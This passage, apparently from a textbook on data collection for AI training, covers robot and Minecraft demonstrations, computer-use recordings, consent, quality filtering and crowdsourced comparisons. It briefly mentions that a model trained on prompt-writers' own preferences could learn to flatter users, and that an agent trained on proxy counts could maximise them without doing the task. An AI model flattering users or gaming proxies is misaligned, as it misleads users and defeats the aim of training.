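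Teleoperation records an operator's commands but not the reasons for them. A robot arm that stops for two seconds above a box looks the same whether the operator was planning the next move or had lost sight of the handle. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) recommends recording the operator's intent along with the commands, and treats collection as an experiment with a protocol. BEDD's contractors could have described their intent, since OpenAI had first hired them to narrate their play, but the organisers did not ask for narration on the BASALT tasks.

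Filming people as they do the task with their own hands is much easier. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, recorded six people at ten tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups and closing a drawer, with three cameras around the table and a fourth on the person's helmet. This gave 2,000 videos, a little over seven hours in all. The videos don't show what a robot should do with its joints, a limit of human video that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Zero-WAM*. Gu and colleagues supplied the robot's movements separately, by having motion-planning software do the same tasks in simulation. That worked because a program could check for success, such as whether the drawer was shut. Their approach does not yet extend to open-ended tasks, which they left out partly because success in them is so hard to verify.

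The warehouse project also uses a compromise, a handheld gripper fitted with sensors. People move it freely, and the paths it records closely match those the robot would take.

Large robot datasets also tend to be repetitive. Zhou and colleagues found that many recordings in five public collections showed operators repeating the same task. They limited how many recordings of each of those tasks they used in training, so that these tasks would not dominate. Collectors can avoid some of this repetition by assigning tasks in advance, as BEDD's organisers did, though BEDD has only four tasks.

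### Writing an answer

Demonstrations for language models mostly come from contractors who write answers to prompts, like the 40 or so whom OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. *WebGPT* (2021), about an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, describes such work in more detail. Ten contractors from Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, including comparisons, and 46 from the data company Surge AI provided the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They watched a video, read detailed instructions and completed a paid trial of a few hours, after which the researchers checked their work by hand. Like BEDD's contractors, they were paid by the hour rather than by the task.

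One demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, more than twice as long as a village house demonstration. The top five contractors provided around half of the data, so a model trained on it learns to a large extent how five people like to answer questions. This may be fine if they answer well, but the total of 56 contractors overstates the variety in the data.

A written answer does not record the work behind it. The writer may have read four pages, rejected two, and deleted a paragraph after checking a date. A model that imitates the finished text may learn to state the date confidently without learning to check it. Demonstrations made in a browser can preserve part of the search if the software logs it.

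### Using a computer

Recorded computer use has more in common with Minecraft, since the person and the agent both use a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The largest difference is that the screen may show anything. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers. The researchers recruited participants through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies. A background program recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. This tree is a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, which software for blind users also relies on. Participants could review and edit each recording before submitting it with a description of the goal.

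The raw recordings contain many tiny mouse movements, so the researchers condensed each recording into a short series of screenshots and actions, 18.6 steps on average. *CUA-Suite* (2026) argues that this discards what happened on the screen between actions, such as a menu opening slowly or the path of the pointer as someone drags a shape. Its dataset, VideoCUA, instead has 55 hours of continuous video.

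*CUA-Suite* also says that the two million screenshots in ScaleCUA, which it calls the largest open dataset, equal less than 20 hours of video at 30 images a second. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is unfair because a screenshot taken at each action covers much more work than a video frame does. By the same measure, AgentNet's roughly 420,000 steps would amount to under four hours, although people certainly spent far longer on its 22,625 tasks. Screenshots suit tasks made of separate clicks and typing, while drawing or video editing needs a continuous record. BEDD keeps every step, including those in which the player does nothing. Milani and colleagues remove the idle steps only when they train, so other users can keep them.

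### Consent, privacy and licences

Researchers need to settle how they may use the recordings before anyone starts, because contractors move on and are hard to find again. BEDD's advertisement told applicants that the software would collect and upload their play data and voice, and nothing unrelated to Minecraft. It did not mention training AI, although the wording used for VPT did. Neither text mentions publishing the recordings. The contractors may well have learned of these uses in some other way, but the published record does not show what they agreed to.

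A voice can identify someone far more easily than the way they place blocks can, and contractors who had come to narrate their play might have left their microphones on. Milani and colleagues say they will not release any narration recorded by accident, but a recorder with no access to the microphone would have been a better safeguard.

Recording someone's own computer carries greater risks, since a message from a friend can pop up during a task. The AgentNet participants signed consent forms, and the researchers added several layers of privacy protection. Letting people review a recording before they submit it is probably the most useful measure, because they know best what is private. Head cameras worn at work may also film colleagues who have not signed a consent form.

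BEDD's data carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the licence notice stays attached. But a licence can only cover rights that the publisher holds, and Minecraft itself is Microsoft's intellectual property, according to a dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The page offers a cleaned copy of OpenAI's related contractor recordings. Its compiler found 1,011 dead links and 29 unreadable action files among the originals, which left 5,460 usable recordings.

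The same could happen to BEDD's demonstrations, which are on an OpenAI server and have no DOI, the permanent identifier used to track publications. The much smaller set of human comparisons has a DOI and is in a public archive. A research group that publishes hundreds of gigabytes of data should budget for storage that will outlast the project.

Much of this belongs in a *datasheet*, a document in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about how it was made. Milani and colleagues provide one for BEDD and state plainly in it that nobody checked every recording by hand, but it has no entry on consent or ethics review. They also answer "Not to our knowledge" when asked whether information is missing from individual recordings, although their appendix mentions the episodes that lack their first five minutes.

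A datasheet for demonstrations should state at least:

- who the demonstrators were, how skilled they were, and how much of the data each of them produced
- the exact instructions, example videos and later clarifications, with the version of the recorder that went with them
- what the recorder captured, how often, and what the researchers removed before release
- the number of hours, episodes and files, counted separately
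- known faults, the rules used to repair them, and how often those rules fail
- how much the demonstrators earned, and whether by the hour or by the task
- what they agreed to, who reviewed the ethics, and whether they can withdraw a recording
- the licence, any rights that other people hold, and who will fix a broken link

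## Judging and filtering demonstrations

A recording with no technical faults can still be a bad demonstration. Researchers use "quality" to mean at least four things: whether the demonstrator completed the task; whether they did it skilfully, with few mistakes and little wasted movement; whether they did much the same thing each time they faced the same situation; and whether a policy trained on the demonstration gets better at the task.

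These properties often go together, but not always. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a robot operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The operator completes the task, perhaps skilfully, but the spoon may slip out of the gripper when a robot copies them. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that an operator may see an object that the robot's cameras don't capture. The policy then can't predict the operator's actions from its images, however skilled the operator is.

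### What BEDD counts as success

BEDD labels 95% of its demonstrations as successes, from 92% for the village house to 98% for the waterfall. The label means only that the player ended the episode by hand instead of dying or running out of time. Since contractors had instructions to quit when they had finished, the label is decent evidence that the player thought the task was done. It doesn't show that the house matched the village or that the pen held two animals.

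BEDD's success label can be wrong in both directions. In one FindCave episode, the player quit after less than two seconds, probably by a misclick, and this counts as a success. In 67 others, the player found a cave but, instead of quitting, explored it, left, and went looking for more caves. Several players finished a waterfall and then stared at it for minutes until time ran out. BEDD counts those 67 episodes and the waterfall ones as failures, although most of what the players did was right.

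The 67 episodes make up about 1% of the cave recordings but roughly one in six of those without a success label. If they all ran to the three-minute limit, they contain nearly 4% of the training steps for the task. Their file names share a prefix, so they may well come from a single contractor who misunderstood the instructions. Filtering by the success label would discard 67 good searches, while keeping the episodes whole would train a policy to walk out of caves. Cutting each recording when the player enters the first cave would be better because it keeps the search, though it adds no examples of stopping.

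Milani and colleagues found these cases by sorting the episodes on various measures and looking at the extremes. They put the outliers at less than 1% of the dataset and released everything as collected, with a list of episodes that may contain errors. That percentage includes only what the search found, so it is not an estimate of how many demonstrations are bad. For example, a house of ordinary size in the wrong style would not have stood out. Watching a random sample would give such an estimate. If 200 random episodes contained no failures, one could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1.5%. At BEDD's average episode length, watching 200 episodes would take five and a half hours.

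### Proxies for quality

Milani and colleagues suggest three rough measures for monitoring an agent during training: the number of right mouse clicks, typically between 20 and 40 for the waterfall and pen tasks; episode length, as a proxy for task difficulty; and the number of steps with a movement key pressed, as a proxy for distance travelled. These measures detect failure better than success. An agent that never moves has probably not found a cave, and one that places no blocks has not built a pen, but an agent with normal counts may still have failed the task.

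The counts track progress only because the contractors were trying to do the task, whereas an agent trained to maximise the counts is not. Selecting demonstrations by a proxy can also go wrong. Someone who kept the shortest cave episodes to find the most efficient players would pick the two-second misclick first, followed closely by an episode of under three seconds in which the player did find a cave.

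### Skilled and unskilled operators

The best-known experiment on demonstrator skill comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a collection that includes demonstrations by operators who steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones. For most tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) gave 50 each. The tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to another bin (Can), fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square), passing a hammer between two arms (Transport, which needed pairs of operators), and assembling a frame to hang a wrench on (Tool Hang).

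The researchers compared six learning algorithms. Plain cloning chooses each action from the current situation alone. Cloning with memory also uses information from earlier steps. HBC, a two-level form of cloning, predicts where the robot should be shortly and then chooses actions to get there. BCQ and CQL are *offline reinforcement learning* algorithms. They estimate which actions lead to reward using only recordings with reward labels, here 1 for completing the task. IRIS combines such estimates with memory. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for policies given the exact positions of objects.

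| Task and operators | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | HBC | IRIS | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift, skilled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Lift, mixed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 |
| Can, skilled | 95.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can, mixed | 86.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, skilled | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
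| Square, mixed | 52.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Transport, skilled | 17.3 | 71.3 | 48.6 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Transport, mixed | 11.3 | 65.3 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Tool Hang, skilled | 29.3 | 19.3 | 30.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran 50 trials of each policy at regular intervals during training and reported the best result. This much testing is rarely practical on a real robot. The obvious shortcut, choosing the version that best predicts demonstrations held back from training, works badly. In one experiment on Square, that version succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best version. Low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a policy, or the data behind it, is good.

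On Square, the researchers also trained on the data of different groups separately.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Two adequate | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Adequate and experienced | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One skilled operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

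Adding the worst operators' 100 demonstrations to the best operators' data lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. This is likely because a policy with memory can identify from its recent actions which operator's style it is following, while plain cloning may switch between styles halfway through a movement. However, the gain for cloning with memory is about as large as the variation between training runs, and it disappeared when the policy worked from camera images, where success fell from 60.0% to 57.3%.

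At 200 demonstrations, data from one skilled operator beat data from every mixture of groups. That operator was probably more consistent as well as more skilful, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of skill and consistency. But 100 of that operator's demonstrations gave 67.3% with memory, almost the same as 100 from the two experienced operators. Using two operators instead of one seems to have mattered little as long as both were good.

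The value of extra data also depended on the task. With a fifth of the skilled operator's demonstrations, cloning with memory reached 96.7% on Lift and 76.7% on Can. With a fifth, half and all of the demonstrations, it reached 38.7%, 67.3% and 84.0% on Square, and 6.7%, 44.0% and 71.3% on Transport. Discarding demonstrations is therefore riskier on a hard task, where the policy would still benefit from more.

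Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning works well on machine-made data but poorly on human data. Their machine-made recordings, most of which never succeeded, came from agents at several stages of training. On the machine-made Lift data, BCQ had a success rate of 91.3%, compared with 65.3% for plain behavioral cloning. On the Square data from six human operators, BCQ reached only 14.0%, compared with 52.7% for cloning. CQL reached only 1.3% on the machine-made Can data, so the favorable conclusion about machine-made data applies mostly to BCQ.

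In a further test, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, throwing the can out of the workspace in the failures. BCQ succeeded only 44.7% of the time, even though the reward labels distinguished successes from failures. Cloning with memory, which does not use the labels, reached 70.0% and would have been nearly perfect if trained only on the successes. Later algorithms may do better than these 2021 results, but the results still show that a method's performance on machine-generated data is weak evidence of how it will perform on human demonstrations.

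### Using the policy's own trial runs

Even a large dataset can make a model worse. Hejna and colleagues note that DROID, which has 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions, hurt the performance of the robot model OpenVLA, so OpenVLA's developers gave the data much less weight. Checking that many recordings by hand would be tedious, and people might not recognise the bad ones, so several recent methods rank demonstrations automatically.

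Chen and colleagues treat the failures of a trained policy as evidence about the demonstrations behind it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save copies at several stages of training.
2. Let each copy attempt the task and record which runs succeed.
3. For each copy except the last, train a small classifier that looks at the robot's pose at a single moment and predicts whether the run will succeed. Keep the classifier that does best on the last copy's runs.
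4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration. Discard those that score below the average for the runs the classifier learned from, and train a new policy on the rest.

The third step guards against a classifier that has only learned the quirks of one copy. Without this step, average success on a simulated version of the square-nut task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%. The policy trained on all the demonstrations had reached 79.9%, and adding its own successful runs to the full set raised that to 88.2%.

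On four real-robot tasks, filtering raised success by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured in 30 trials each. The filter dropped demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap, which few human checkers would have marked as mistakes. Training and selecting the classifiers took 100 to 125 trial runs per task on the real robot. In simulation, fewer than 100 were enough to reach 92.0%.

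The method needs a policy that succeeds at least sometimes. In a long task that involved filling a cup with jellybeans, the first policy never finished, so the researchers scored five subtasks instead. Filtering then raised full success from zero to 20%. The policy must also reproduce all the strategies in the data, since the trial runs provide no evidence about a strategy that never appears in them. Most of the test datasets were easier than real ones in this respect, because the researchers had deliberately mixed distinct strategies, some of them scripted. The partly crowdsourced jellybean data is a more realistic test. A classifier given only the robot's pose could also mistake a difficult starting position for a bad strategy.

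### Estimating each demonstration's influence

Trial runs can also show which demonstrations made the policy act as it did. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the policy's success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It approximates this effect by applying *influence functions* to the already trained policy, because retraining the policy once for every demonstration would take far too much computation.

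Let $\xi$ be a demonstration and $\tau$ a trial run of $H$ steps, with $R(\tau)=1$ if the run succeeds and $-1$ if it fails. For a step $(s,a)$ in the demonstration and a step $(s',a')$ in the run, let $\psi$ be the estimated change in the log probability of action $a'$ when $(s,a)$ gets a little more weight. The influence of the demonstration is then an average over runs:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

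A demonstration's influence rises when it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and falls when it does the same for failed runs. Suppose there are two runs, and the sums divided by $H$ are 0.3 for the success and 0.5 for the failure. The influence is $(0.3-0.5)/2=-0.1$, so the demonstration does more harm than good, even if the person who recorded it completed the task. Influence can also help choose among newly recorded demonstrations.

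Agia and colleagues report that less than a third of the robomimic data, chosen in this way, can be enough to train policies as good as the best available. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which develops the method further, notes that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and that the scores can be very noisy when there are few trial runs.

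### Measuring the recordings alone

Both of these methods need the robot to act, which costs time and can be unsafe with a half-trained policy. Hejna and colleagues work from the recordings alone, using the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S).$$

Here $H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall, and $H(A\mid S)$ measures how unpredictable they remain once the situation is known. If a robot moves left half the time and right half the time, and the position of the object always determines the direction, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the operator instead chooses the direction at random, it is zero, because knowing the situation doesn't help predict the action. It is also zero if the operator always moves the robot left, so a dataset can't score well just by repeating one action.

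DemInf compresses situations and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates each step's contribution from its nearest neighbours in the dataset, and averages these estimates over each demonstration. Filtering with it improved results on robomimic by 5 to 10%. DemInf assumes that every demonstration completes the task, so someone has to remove the failures first.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a score that is much faster to compute. They take the path of the robot's gripper, split each of its three coordinates into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform, and add up the power at all frequencies. If $X(\Omega)$ is the strength of the oscillation at frequency $\Omega$, each coordinate contributes $\sum_\Omega |X(\Omega)|^2$. They interpret a high total as a sign of jerky, uncertain movement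 and discard the demonstrations with the highest totals. Ranking a dataset took 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID.

The tests of the three methods used data from robomimic's six operators and from Layman2, a collection of demonstrations by 15 non-experts. Each method removed half of the data. "Operator skill" means removing demonstrations according to the skill labels in the datasets. The figures are success rates in percent.

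| Data and policy input | Unfiltered | Operator skill | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| robomimic Can, positions | 91 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| robomimic Square, positions | 87 | 85 | 89 | 77 | 90 |
| Layman2 Can, positions | 31 | 71 | 78 | 21 | 86 |
| Layman2 Square, positions | 44 | 73 | 66 | 27 | 79 |
| robomimic Can, images | 97 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| robomimic Square, images | 87 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 85 |
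| Layman2 Can, images | 5 | 27 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Layman2 Square, images | 21 | 29 | 28 | 8 | 34 |
| Mean | 58 | 72 | 71 | 53 | 74 |

Filtering made a large difference with the beginners' data but little with robomimic's. On robomimic's Square task with position inputs, even removing the least skilled operators' demonstrations did not help. Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults to give 15 to 20 demonstrations each to teach a real robot to open a microwave. Discarding 40% of these demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, although DemInf worked better on one participant's data.

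There is a problem with the explanation, however. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, the total power of a path with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_\Omega |X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x(t)|^2,$$

where $x(t)$ is the position at step $t$. The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the positions. A gripper that moves smoothly through 0, 1, 2 and 3 scores $4\times(0+1+4+9)=56$, and so does one that jumps from 0 to 3, back to 1 and on to 2. Unless the software does something that the published formula leaves out, the score can't measure jerkiness. It measures how long the demonstration lasts and how far the gripper is from the origin of the coordinates. Taking twice as long over the same positions quadruples it.

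The score may still work, because beginners are slower. In robomimic, the two experienced operators averaged 185 steps on the Square task and the two inexperienced operators averaged 357. Mandlekar and colleagues had already used demonstration length as a proxy for skill. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with path length and jerk but not with duration, which is worth trying first.

CUPID, the method proposed by Agia and colleagues, did worse here than no filtering at all. Their own paper found that rules of thumb about quality can do worse than choosing demonstrations at random. Too few trial runs might explain CUPID's poor result, but so might other differences in set-up. Each team tested its rivals' methods under its own conditions, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either result.

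### When filtering does harm

A demonstrator who drops a can, picks it up and finishes the task produces a longer and less predictable recording than one who makes no mistake. Filters based on duration or consistency will tend to discard it. Yet it may be one of the few recordings from which a cloned policy can learn to recover from such a mistake. Sojib and colleagues accept that recoveries and unusual situations in beginners' data are valuable, but argue that filtering by their score removes only demonstrations that stray too far. They did not separately test whether policies trained on the filtered data still recover from mistakes.

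Filtering may also remove rare strategies, for a similar reason. In BEDD, a filter that favours typical behaviour could remove most examples of houses in an uncommon village style. This might not show in the average success rate. If that village comes up in 5% of trials, a policy that always fails there loses at most five percentage points overall, which an improvement elsewhere could easily hide. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of situations a policy is prepared for. They recommend it for the last stage of training on a particular task and advise against it for *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from broad data.

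Researchers can avoid some of this harm by filtering segments instead of whole demonstrations, which keeps a good recovery from a clumsy recording. In Chen and colleagues' simulated task, filtering segments worked nearly as well as filtering whole demonstrations, with 93.4% success against 94.4%. Researchers can also count how many demonstrations remain for each starting situation and each strategy, and test the new policy from states where something has already gone wrong. To check whether the score does better than chance, they can compare the results with those from removing the same number of demonstrations at random.

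Dataset publishers have another reason to be cautious about filtering, because the robomimic results show that the same demonstrations can hurt one algorithm and help another. BEDD releases everything and lists the suspect episodes, so each user can decide which to remove. To run Demo-SCORE or CUPID on the village-house task, though, users would need to know which trial runs succeeded. No program can judge that, so a person would have to watch up to 20 hours of video to label 100 runs at twelve minutes each.

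## Collecting comparisons

For BEDD's second dataset, 65 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, judged 3,049 pairs of videos between November 2022 and January 2023, taking about 273 hours in total. The videos showed 17 players: agents from 13 competition teams, a baseline trained by behavioural cloning, an agent that acted at random, and two expert humans from the BEDD team. The organisers collected the comparisons to rank the teams, but collecting comparisons to train a reward model involves most of the same steps.

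### Choosing the pairs

Milani and colleagues had a program choose which pairs of players to compare, rather than spreading the 3,049 comparisons evenly. TrueSkill, the rating system behind the ranking, keeps an uncertainty for each player, and the program picked the pair whose result would reduce this uncertainty most. Seventeen players give 136 possible pairings on each task, or 544 on all four, so an even spread would have covered each pairing five or six times.

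If judges prefer one player with probability $p$, the variance of a single answer is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the players are evenly matched and 0.0475 when one of them wins 95% of the time. Judges' time is therefore better spent on close contests than on those with a predictable winner, such as an expert against an agent that presses random keys.

Close contests, however, are the hardest to judge. Shah and colleagues report that the 2021 results were very noisy where agents behaved alike, and think a second round of judging might have reordered the top three teams. A program that selects close contests will also raise the share of draws, so the draw rate partly reflects how the pairs were chosen.

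Both videos in a pair started from the same place in the same Minecraft world. Otherwise a judge might prefer a player just for starting next to a cave. Language-model comparisons similarly show two answers to the same prompt.

Language models can easily generate more answers than people could compare. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a step that filters the answers before annotators see them, which reduces the human work.

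### Recruiting and testing the judges

To see the job, workers had to have completed at least 10,000 tasks on MTurk, with employers accepting 99% of their work. They then took a short multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. To pass, they had to correctly tick or leave blank at least 65% of the boxes.

The quiz was easy to pass. On a rough count, two thirds of the options in the published version are correct, so a worker who ticked every box would have scored close to the pass mark. Adding more wrong options would have fixed this. The quiz also tested knowledge of the game rather than the ability to judge attempts at a task, which was the job. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course on what data collectors can learn from survey research, recommends that annotators pass a set of items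 with agreed answers before they start. For BEDD, the organisers could have used a few pairs of videos they had already judged.

Screening workers by acceptance rate did not keep out low-quality answers either. Milani and colleagues discarded 417 of them, 12% of the answers they received, from workers who had met every condition.

Eight contractors provided all the comparisons in 2021, so the move to 65 workers made the ranking less dependent on a few people's tastes. Still, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so together they supplied at least a third of the data. The most active worker supplied 10%.

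### Designing the form

Judges saw the task description and the two videos side by side, and could look at example videos with explanations of what made them good. They answered the factual questions first, then four to seven comparative questions, for which the options were the left player, the right player, a draw or "N/A". Finally, they chose the better player overall or declared a draw, and wrote the 100-character justification. This produced 27,905 recorded answers, about nine per pair.

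Asking for the overall choice last makes judges look at the details first, but the earlier questions may influence the choice. On the waterfall and house forms, judges had to say which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player" just before making the overall choice. That could lead them to count robotic movement against an agent even if it did the task well. In one published reason, a judge complained that a player "behaved like a bot", though this player had also done nothing. Asking half the judges for the overall choice first would have shown whether the order mattered.

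The waterfall form contained the same snowball mistake as BEDD's appendix, although a later factual question correctly treated the end of the video as the picture. A judge who waited for a snowball could have concluded that neither player took a picture, and the form's instructions were to answer "Draw" in that case. A draw could mean two equally good pictures, two equally bad ones or no pictures. A separate answer for "neither player did this" would have distinguished the last case from the other two.

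Eckman and colleagues advise testing a form on a few annotators first, and putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link. Such a test might well have caught the snowball if the organisers had asked the annotators to explain their answers.

The instructions did tell judges that the organisers might publish their answers, which the published job advertisement for the demonstrators did not.

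### What the comparisons cost

The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75, or $15 an hour. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, which made their actual pay about $44 an hour. (The times for the 3,049 valid answers average 5.4 minutes. The lower figure may include discarded answers.)

The whole collection cost $14,849.16:

$$\frac{\$14{,}849.16}{3{,}049}\approx \$4.87 \text{ per comparison.}$$

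The payments of $3.75 for valid answers add up to only $11,434. The other $3,415 includes bonuses for workers who helped debug the form, and probably Amazon's fees and pay for some of the discarded answers. A budget based only on the advertised price would have been about a quarter too low.

A short pilot would have shown that the job took a third of the expected time. At the average speed, workers would still have earned $15 an hour if paid $1.28, though the higher pay may have attracted better judges. A fixed price also rewards haste, which is the larger problem. A worker who finished in two minutes earned $112 an hour. BEDD's demonstrators were paid by the hour, so they had no such incentive to rush.

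Some judges probably hurried. For the village house task, they took slightly less time to compare two videos, fill in the form and write a reason than demonstrators had taken to build one house. Unless the agents' videos were much shorter than the demonstrations, many judges must have played both videos at once, sped them up or skipped parts.

### What draws do to the data

Judges declared a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021 and in 28 to 44% in 2022. The table gives the counts for 2022.

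| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Decisive answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 472 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 510 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 411 |
| Total | 3,049 | 1,135 | 1,914 |

The pen task had 192 more comparisons than the cave task but slightly fewer decisive answers, meaning answers that name a winner rather than a draw. The organisers say they collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because of the draws, but the house task received only nine more than the cave task and ended up with the fewest decisive answers.

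Across all four tasks, each decisive answer cost $7.76. At the 2021 draw rate, the same 3,049 comparisons would have produced about 610 decisive answers at $24 each. Getting 1,914 decisive answers would have taken 9,570 comparisons and about $46,600. Draws suggest that two players are close, but they provide little information about which to prefer.

Milani and colleagues take the lower draw rate as support for the new set-up, but note that the change from contractors to MTurk workers may explain it. The agents had also improved, since teams could now start from VPT. The 2022 comparisons included two expert humans and a random agent, none of which appear on the 2021 leaderboard. Pairs with one of these players are often easy to decide, which lowers the draw rate even if the judges and the other agents stay the same.

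Fewer draws do not necessarily mean better judgement, since a worker who clicks left or right at random never declares a draw. The organisers could have shown the new judges a sample of the 2021 videos, using the same form, to help tell the explanations apart.

### Comparing language-model answers

Most language-model comparisons use a graded scale. Lambert describes a common five-point version: A is much better, A is better, tie, B is better, B is much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option and so forces a choice. Training used only which response the annotator preferred. The grades can still help with cleaning the data, for example by flagging weak preferences for a second opinion.

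Forcing annotators to choose hides ties. Suppose the two options are equally good in 40 of 100 pairs. Annotators will split those pairs about 20 to 20, and a reward model can learn from many such labels that the scores should be close. But each of those labels is noise on its own, and nobody can tell afterwards which 40 pairs were ties. Offering a tie is safer if the data will be used to rank methods or study annotators.

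In conversations with several turns, annotators may judge only the last pair of answers or choose one at every turn, in which case the conversation usually continues from the chosen answer. A ten-turn conversation can then produce ten training examples. These examples share a topic and an annotator, so they carry less independent information than examples from ten separate conversations. Long conversations can also dominate the training data because they produce more examples.

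It is also an open question whether the person who writes the prompts should judge the answers. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and a model trained on those choices could learn to flatter its users. A second person could judge instead, but Lambert points out that this is hardly practical in a live conversation, which can't continue until each choice is made.

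#### Using the current model's outputs

The Atari experiments showed why comparisons should cover the system's current behavior as it trains. Researchers call data from the current system *on-policy*. Those who work on language models use the term loosely, and usually include answers from a recent version of the same model.

A reward model trained on comparisons of one language model's answers may miss the faults of another. Suppose an older model often misspells names, while the current one spells them correctly but invents sources. Annotators comparing the older model's answers will mostly prefer the ones with correct spelling, so the resulting reward model may learn little about invented sources. Lambert cites research showing that on-policy data (answers generated by the model being trained) is particularly important for this kind of training, as opposed to data from popular datasets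 that pool answers from many models.

Under a typical six-week contract, a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 such batches. The buyer needs to have its training and evaluation software ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise it can't tell the company what to change, and the data becomes outdated while the buyer finishes the software.

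Collection schedules are hard to change because data companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book mathematics and coding experts well in advance. A team may therefore have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing what it makes with the data, so anyone planning a public dataset should negotiate permission to release it before signing.

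### Screening the answers

Well-meaning annotators can still become careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, people drift towards answering at random to save effort. Collectors commonly check for this using known-answer questions, repeated items, response times and written reasons.

*Known-answer questions*, or golden questions, are items for which the collector already knows what a careful annotator will say. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who pays attention on a share $\theta$ of items and flips a coin on the rest. If a fully attentive person gives the expected answer with probability $p$, this annotator gives it with probability

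$$q=\theta p+\frac{1-\theta}{2}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that an attentive annotator gives the expected answer to a known-answer question. When $p$ is 0.95, an annotator who is attentive half the time and otherwise guesses between two answers gives the expected one 72.5% of the time. If passing requires at least 17 expected answers out of 20, the attentive annotator passes in 98% of cases and the half-attentive one in 16%. When $p$ is 0.7, the two annotators give the expected answer 70% and 60% of the time, and 20 questions can't reliably separate them. Known-answer questions should therefore have near-certain answers. Liu and colleagues add that these questions should look like ordinary items, so that annotators can't recognize them and make an effort only on those.

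In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to click a particular answer. The researchers also propose paying a bonus to annotators who pass. In their theoretical analysis, annotators adapt their effort to the test, so adding questions improves monitoring much more slowly than it would in an ordinary statistical test.

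For open-ended tasks, a known-answer question could penalize judges with unusual taste. A safe question for the village house task would pair a finished house with an empty field. BEDD already contains similar pairs, in which the random agent should lose to a human expert. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent's scores to check that judges' answers make sense overall, and the same pairs could help identify individual careless judges.

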